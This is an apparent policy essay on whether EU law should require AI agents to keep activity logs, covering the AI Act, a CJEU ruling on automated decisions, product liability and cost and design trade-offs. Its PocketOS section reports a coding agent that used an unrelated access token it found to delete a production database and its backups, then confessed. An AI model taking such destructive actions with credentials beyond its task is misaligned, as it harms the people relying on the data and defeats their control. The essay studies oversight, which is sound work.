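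Companies that make general-purpose models have separate duties. They must give technical documentation to firms that build on their models and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses systemic risk, the company must also test it, secure it and report serious incidents. The European Commission says a model's autonomy and use of tools can decide whether it falls in that category. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that, under the voluntary code of practice for these companies, they should test models with tools attached, as part of an agent. Such tests can show what a model tends to do, but they don't record what a customer's agent did on a particular day.

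### The right to an explanation

Data-protection law applies whatever a system's risk class under the AI Act. A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in case C-203/22 that Dun & Bradstreet had to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer could understand which personal data it had used and how. Handing over the algorithm would not be enough, according to the court's summary of the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

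The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell the customer how much different data would have changed the result. A firm can test this counterfactual by replay if it has kept the data and the model version. The Court did not order firms to keep logs, but a firm that kept neither the data nor the model version would find it hard to describe what it "actually applied".

If a firm claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests. National law cannot impose a blanket ban on access to trade secrets.

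The data-protection blog datenschutz notizen notes that the judgment concerns automated decisions under Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). That article covers only decisions that are made solely by automated means and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. It would rarely apply to a scheduling agent's choice of Tuesday over Thursday.

Applicant 117 has a better claim, and this right already applies, unlike the one in Article 86 of the AI Act. The employer could object that the recruiter made the decision, not the agent. But the Court held in 2023 that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. A shortlist that the recruiter accepted without changes is arguably similar.

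### Proving a claim under product liability law

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by defective products, and it counts software as a product. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Suppose a private user's scheduling agent deletes ten years of family photos to make room for attachments. A claim against the provider could go like this:

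1. The user gives the court enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible.
2. The court orders the provider to disclose the relevant evidence it has, with protection for trade secrets.
3. If the provider fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the agent was defective.
4. Once the user has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect.
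5. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court presumes the defect, the causal link or both, provided the user shows that they are likely.

The provider can try to rebut each presumption. The second step is the weak point, because a provider that kept no logs has none to disclose and can argue that it hasn't withheld anything. That rewards keeping few records. But the same provider would struggle to rebut a presumption at the fifth step. Whether providers have more reason to keep records or to avoid keeping them will depend on how readily courts use that step.

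A legal duty to log would shift the advantage to the user. Courts must also presume a defect when a product does not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the damage in question. The directive's preamble gives the example of a product that lacks legally required logging equipment. No such requirement currently applies to a scheduling agent.

Claimants have three years to sue from the time they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and who is liable. Even a provider that voluntarily kept its logs for the AI Act's six-month minimum could have deleted them long before a claim arrived.

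Only natural persons can claim compensation under the directive, and only for death, injury, damage to property that isn't used solely for work, and loss of data that they don't use professionally. Losing a chance at a job isn't on the list, so the directive is unlikely to help applicant 117. It also doesn't help a company whose agent destroys its business data.

### The deletion of PocketOS's database

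This happened to PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms, on 24 April 2026. Its founder, Crane, wrote the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. By Crane's account, the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it hit a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.

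To do this, the agent searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know that it could also delete data. The agent then made one call to Railway, which took nine seconds and deleted the volume that held the live database. The deletion appeared to include the backups, which were in the same volume.

The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that no longer knew who had booked. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and helped its customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data, according to *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which Abdelwahab wrote on Railway's behalf.

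Crane already had much of the trace, including the command, the model's name and the file that had held the token. When he asked the agent why it had deleted the data, it wrote what he called a confession, listing the rules it had broken and saying it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. This explanation is only a declared link. An investigator could check it by replaying the run with an added note that the volume also held live data, but neither account mentions such a test.

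Railway's own records may have been less informative. Abdelwahab writes that Railway's interface treated the call like any other from a command line or an automated script. A log of such calls would show a valid token, but not necessarily that an agent was using it. Article 50 wouldn't have filled this gap even if it had applied in April, because the agent was dealing with a machine, not a person.

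The two accounts also disagree about the token. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens couldn't be limited to particular operations or environments. Abdelwahab replied that Railway did offer tokens limited to one project or environment, but conceded that the set-up process made the broadest kind easiest to choose. A perfect log of the agent's run wouldn't settle this, because somebody created the token before the run began. An investigator would need Railway's record of when the token was created and which options Railway offered at the time.

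### The case for extending the duties

In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Chan and colleagues made a general case for such records, arguing that governing agents requires knowing who uses them, and where, why and how. They assessed identifiers that show which agent is acting, real-time monitoring, and activity logs as ways to find this out. They also compared versions of each measure that differ in how much they reveal and how intrusive they are. Their proposals don't depend on the EU's risk classes.

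One argument for tracing systems outside the high-risk class is that the class is based on an agent's purpose, while harm can also come from what the agent is able to do. Nannini and colleagues point out that the same design can face very different rules depending on its use. An agent that screens CVs has to meet all the high-risk requirements, whereas one that summarises meeting notes has only transparency duties. The PocketOS agent's purpose was to write software, and it did its damage with a token nobody had told it to use. The purpose test is still worth keeping, because the hiring agent can harm applicant 117 just by writing a list, without access to anything dangerous, but this doesn't justify relying on purpose alone.

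An agent's use can also change from arranging meetings one day to ranking job applicants the next. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that providers of general-purpose agents might avoid the high-risk class by describing their products' intended use narrowly. They add that the European Commission's draft guidelines address this by treating a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. A disclaimer alone isn't enough if such uses are still feasible and foreseeable. This works well for hiring or credit scoring, but it wouldn't cover an agent that deletes a database, because that isn't a listed use. Without records of an agent's work, it may also be hard to show that its use changed.

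The third argument is that injured people seldom have the trace that would help prove their case, and the firm that has it may have no duty to keep it. The best reply is that the presumptions in the new liability rules can help a claimant win without knowing exactly what went wrong. However, the presumptions don't cover businesses or most financial losses, and they don't help anyone find out what to repair.

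A high-risk system may also depend on agents that are not classed as high-risk. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that when several agents contribute to a decision, no single log captures all of it. If the hiring agent bought its certificate checks from a general research service, the mistake about applicant 117 might appear only in that service's records. The EU's draft guidelines suggest that linked agents count as one system. The operator could also require those records by contract, but a small operator may have little power to get such terms from a large supplier.

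### The case against

The usual objection is cost. DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for technology companies, warned in 2023 that bringing one AI product to market under the Act could cost a firm of 50 people well over €300,000. Most of that sum probably comes from the quality management system that providers of high-risk systems need. In a 2021 study for the European Commission, Renda and colleagues estimated that setting one up would cost €193,000 to €330,000.

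The same study put the cost of meeting the Act's other main requirements at about €29,000 for a product that cost €170,000 to develop. Documentation and record-keeping made up about €4,400 of this. The estimate assumed that the firm had none of the measures in place, and it didn't cover agents that make dozens of calls in one run.

A rough calculation for agents gives similar amounts. Suppose a firm's agents complete 600 runs each working day, or 150,000 a year, with ten tool calls per run. A small record takes 1 KB per call. A full one takes 0.2 MB per run, as calculated for the hiring agent. An engineer costs €400 a day. The number of days is a guess:

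| | Small record of each action | Full content |
|---|---|---|
| Storage for six months | 0.75 GB | 15 GB |
| Setting up | 3 days | 10 days |
| Upkeep, including requests for access or deletion | Half a day a month | 1 day a month |
| Labour in the first year | €3,600 | €8,800 |
| Labour per run, at 150,000 runs a year | 2.4 cents | 5.9 cents |
| Labour per run, at 2,500 runs a year | €1.44 | €3.52 |

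Storage adds little to the cost, and labour is mostly a fixed cost, so a firm with few runs pays about 60 times as much per run as a firm with many. The obvious solution is to put the duty on the agent's provider, which can build the recording system once for all its customers. However, lawmakers have recently been easing duties. When the European Union amended the Act in July, it weakened the duty to train staff in AI, partly because a strict duty would burden smaller firms.

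Surveillance is a stronger objection, because better software can't remove it entirely. A full log of the scheduling agent's activity would include medical appointments, union meetings and the other people in every email thread. A coding agent's log could show an employer how long each programmer spent on each task. Data-protection law requires firms to collect no more personal data than they need, which makes it hard to justify keeping all these records in case something goes wrong.

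But the EU's privacy authorities also care about accountability. In January 2026 the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor opposed a plan to stop registering systems that providers had exempted from the high-risk class. Recording actions but not the text of messages would partly address both privacy and accountability concerns.

*Right to History* (2026) proposes instead that users hold the records themselves. It argues that Article 12 assumes a provider controls the log, while an agent on someone's own computer may have no such provider, and that a log should be a user's right as much as a firm's duty. This works well when the user needs the evidence, but badly when the user's agent has harmed somebody else, who would then depend on the user to keep and share an unflattering record. Someone who uses an agent for purely private purposes has no duties as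 a deployer under the Act.

Logs also attract thieves because they can contain secrets. The command that deleted PocketOS's data contained the access token, so a full trace would have contained it too. Anyone who stole that trace before PocketOS cancelled the token could have used the token to delete more data. Redaction can remove known kinds of secrets, but Wang and colleagues list auditing that protects privacy as an open problem.

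Firms may object that logs would reveal their standing instructions and other trade secrets. The Court of Justice's approach is a good reply, because it lets a judge or authority examine the material without publishing it. The objection is stronger against proposals to send every log to a regulator in advance.

Finally, most records would go unread, because checking 150,000 runs at one minute each would take 2,500 hours, more than a full-time employee works in a year. They could still be useful after an accident, as long as they contain the right links. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a bare log may satisfy part of a recording duty without answering the question an overseer has to decide. If one line shows that an agent opened a file and another shows a deletion, an investigator still needs to know whether the token used for the deletion came from that file.

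Crane's list of remedies suggests another limit, since none of them is a log. He asked for confirmations that an agent can't complete by itself, tokens with narrower permissions, separate backups, published recovery times, and safety controls outside the model's instructions. Railway's main repair was to make deletions through its interface reversible for 48 hours, which would have prevented most of the harm even without any records.

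### Four possible designs

**Voluntary logging.** Singapore's digital ministry announced guidance for organisations that deploy agents in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026). According to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, it covers every organisation that deploys agents in Singapore, whether it builds or buys them. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. The legal publisher Mondaq says the framework recommends logging an agent's planning and reasoning, and setting points at which a person must approve the next step. The guidance therefore covers far more agents than Article 12, but it can't compel organisations to keep records, and those with the worst practices are probably the least likely to follow it.

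Every agent would keep a small record of each action it takes outside the conversation: the time, the agent and model version, the person it acted for, the credential it used, and any approval. The record would not include the text of prompts or messages.

EU rules on financial trading offer a precedent, because they require traceability regardless of how risky an algorithm is. Trading venues must keep records of orders for five years, and each record must identify the person or algorithm responsible for the investment decision. Trading firms give each algorithm its own code and use that code consistently. A rule like this would be harder to apply to agents, because trading orders have a standard form and regulators already supervise the firms. The records identify which algorithm placed an order but don't explain why it did so.

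For agents, the difficult part is joining the records. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that existing audit methods assume one application and one transaction. When several agents work together, an auditor has to combine logs from different organisations to find out who authorised an action, on what basis and for what purpose. A universal record would therefore need a shared run identifier passed with each call. Such an identifier could have shown Railway that an agent was making the call.

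**Logging duties could depend on an agent's permissions or on whether it can take irreversible actions.** An agent that can delete data, spend money or change who has access to a system would have to keep a full trace, while one that can only read a calendar would have no logging duty. This fits the advice of Nannini and colleagues that providers should start by listing all of an agent's external actions, data flows and connected systems, and the people it affects.

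The PocketOS case exposes a flaw in this design. Nobody had knowingly given the agent permission to delete live data, so a duty based on the permissions the company intended would never have taken effect. The duty has to depend on what the agent can reach, including any credentials left in files. But a company can't apply that test either if it doesn't know what a token can do.

A duty triggered by the action avoids this problem, because the service that carries out the deletion can recognise it. But by then the steps that explain the deletion have already happened, so the agent's software would have to keep every trace for a short time and save it permanently only if such an action followed.

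"Irreversible" also needs a definition. Nobody can unsend a meeting invitation, but few people would want a full trace of every invitation. A list of actions, such as deletions, payments and changes of access rights, would be easier to apply. If the duty covered only irreversible actions, firms would also have a reason to add a delay like Railway's.

China's guidance leans towards full logging for all systems. Its AI safety framework requires operators of large-model services to log both system and user activity, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). China's computer emergency response centre has also called for complete operational logs for the open-source agent OpenClaw. Full logging gives investigators the most evidence, but it also creates the greatest risks of surveillance and theft. Extending Article 12 to every agent might not achieve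 full logging, because the article specifies so little.

Here is how each design would treat the two agents:

| Design | Meeting-scheduling agent | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary logging | Whatever the provider chooses to keep | Whatever the provider chooses; PocketOS had the command and the agent's explanation without any duty |
| Small universal record | Invitations sent or cancelled, and for whom, without the emails | Commands that change something, with the model version and an identifier for the token |
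| Triggered duties | Nothing for suggesting times; a full trace if it deletes mail or makes payments | A full trace once it can reach live data, or from a short-term store after a deletion |
| Full logging | Every email and calendar entry it read | Every file, prompt and command, including any secrets left in them |

Full logging is hard to justify for the scheduling agent because its mistakes are usually minor and visible, and its records are unusually private. Even the small record would show whom somebody met and when, so it should stay with the user or their employer unless there is a dispute.

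The coding agent needs more than the small record, which would have shown PocketOS which agent deleted the volume and with which token, but not why the agent searched for a token. Combining the second and third designs would cover both questions. The provider would build in the small record for every run and keep the full trace for, say, 30 days, then delete the trace unless the agent had taken a listed action or somebody had complained. At 600 runs a working day, this temporary store would hold about 2.6 GB.

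The drawback is that if harm is discovered on day 31, only the small record will remain. That is a reasonable risk for a deleted database, which people notice at once. It is less reasonable for a coding agent that adds a security flaw, because the flaw may go unnoticed for a year. Changes to live software therefore probably belong on the list too.
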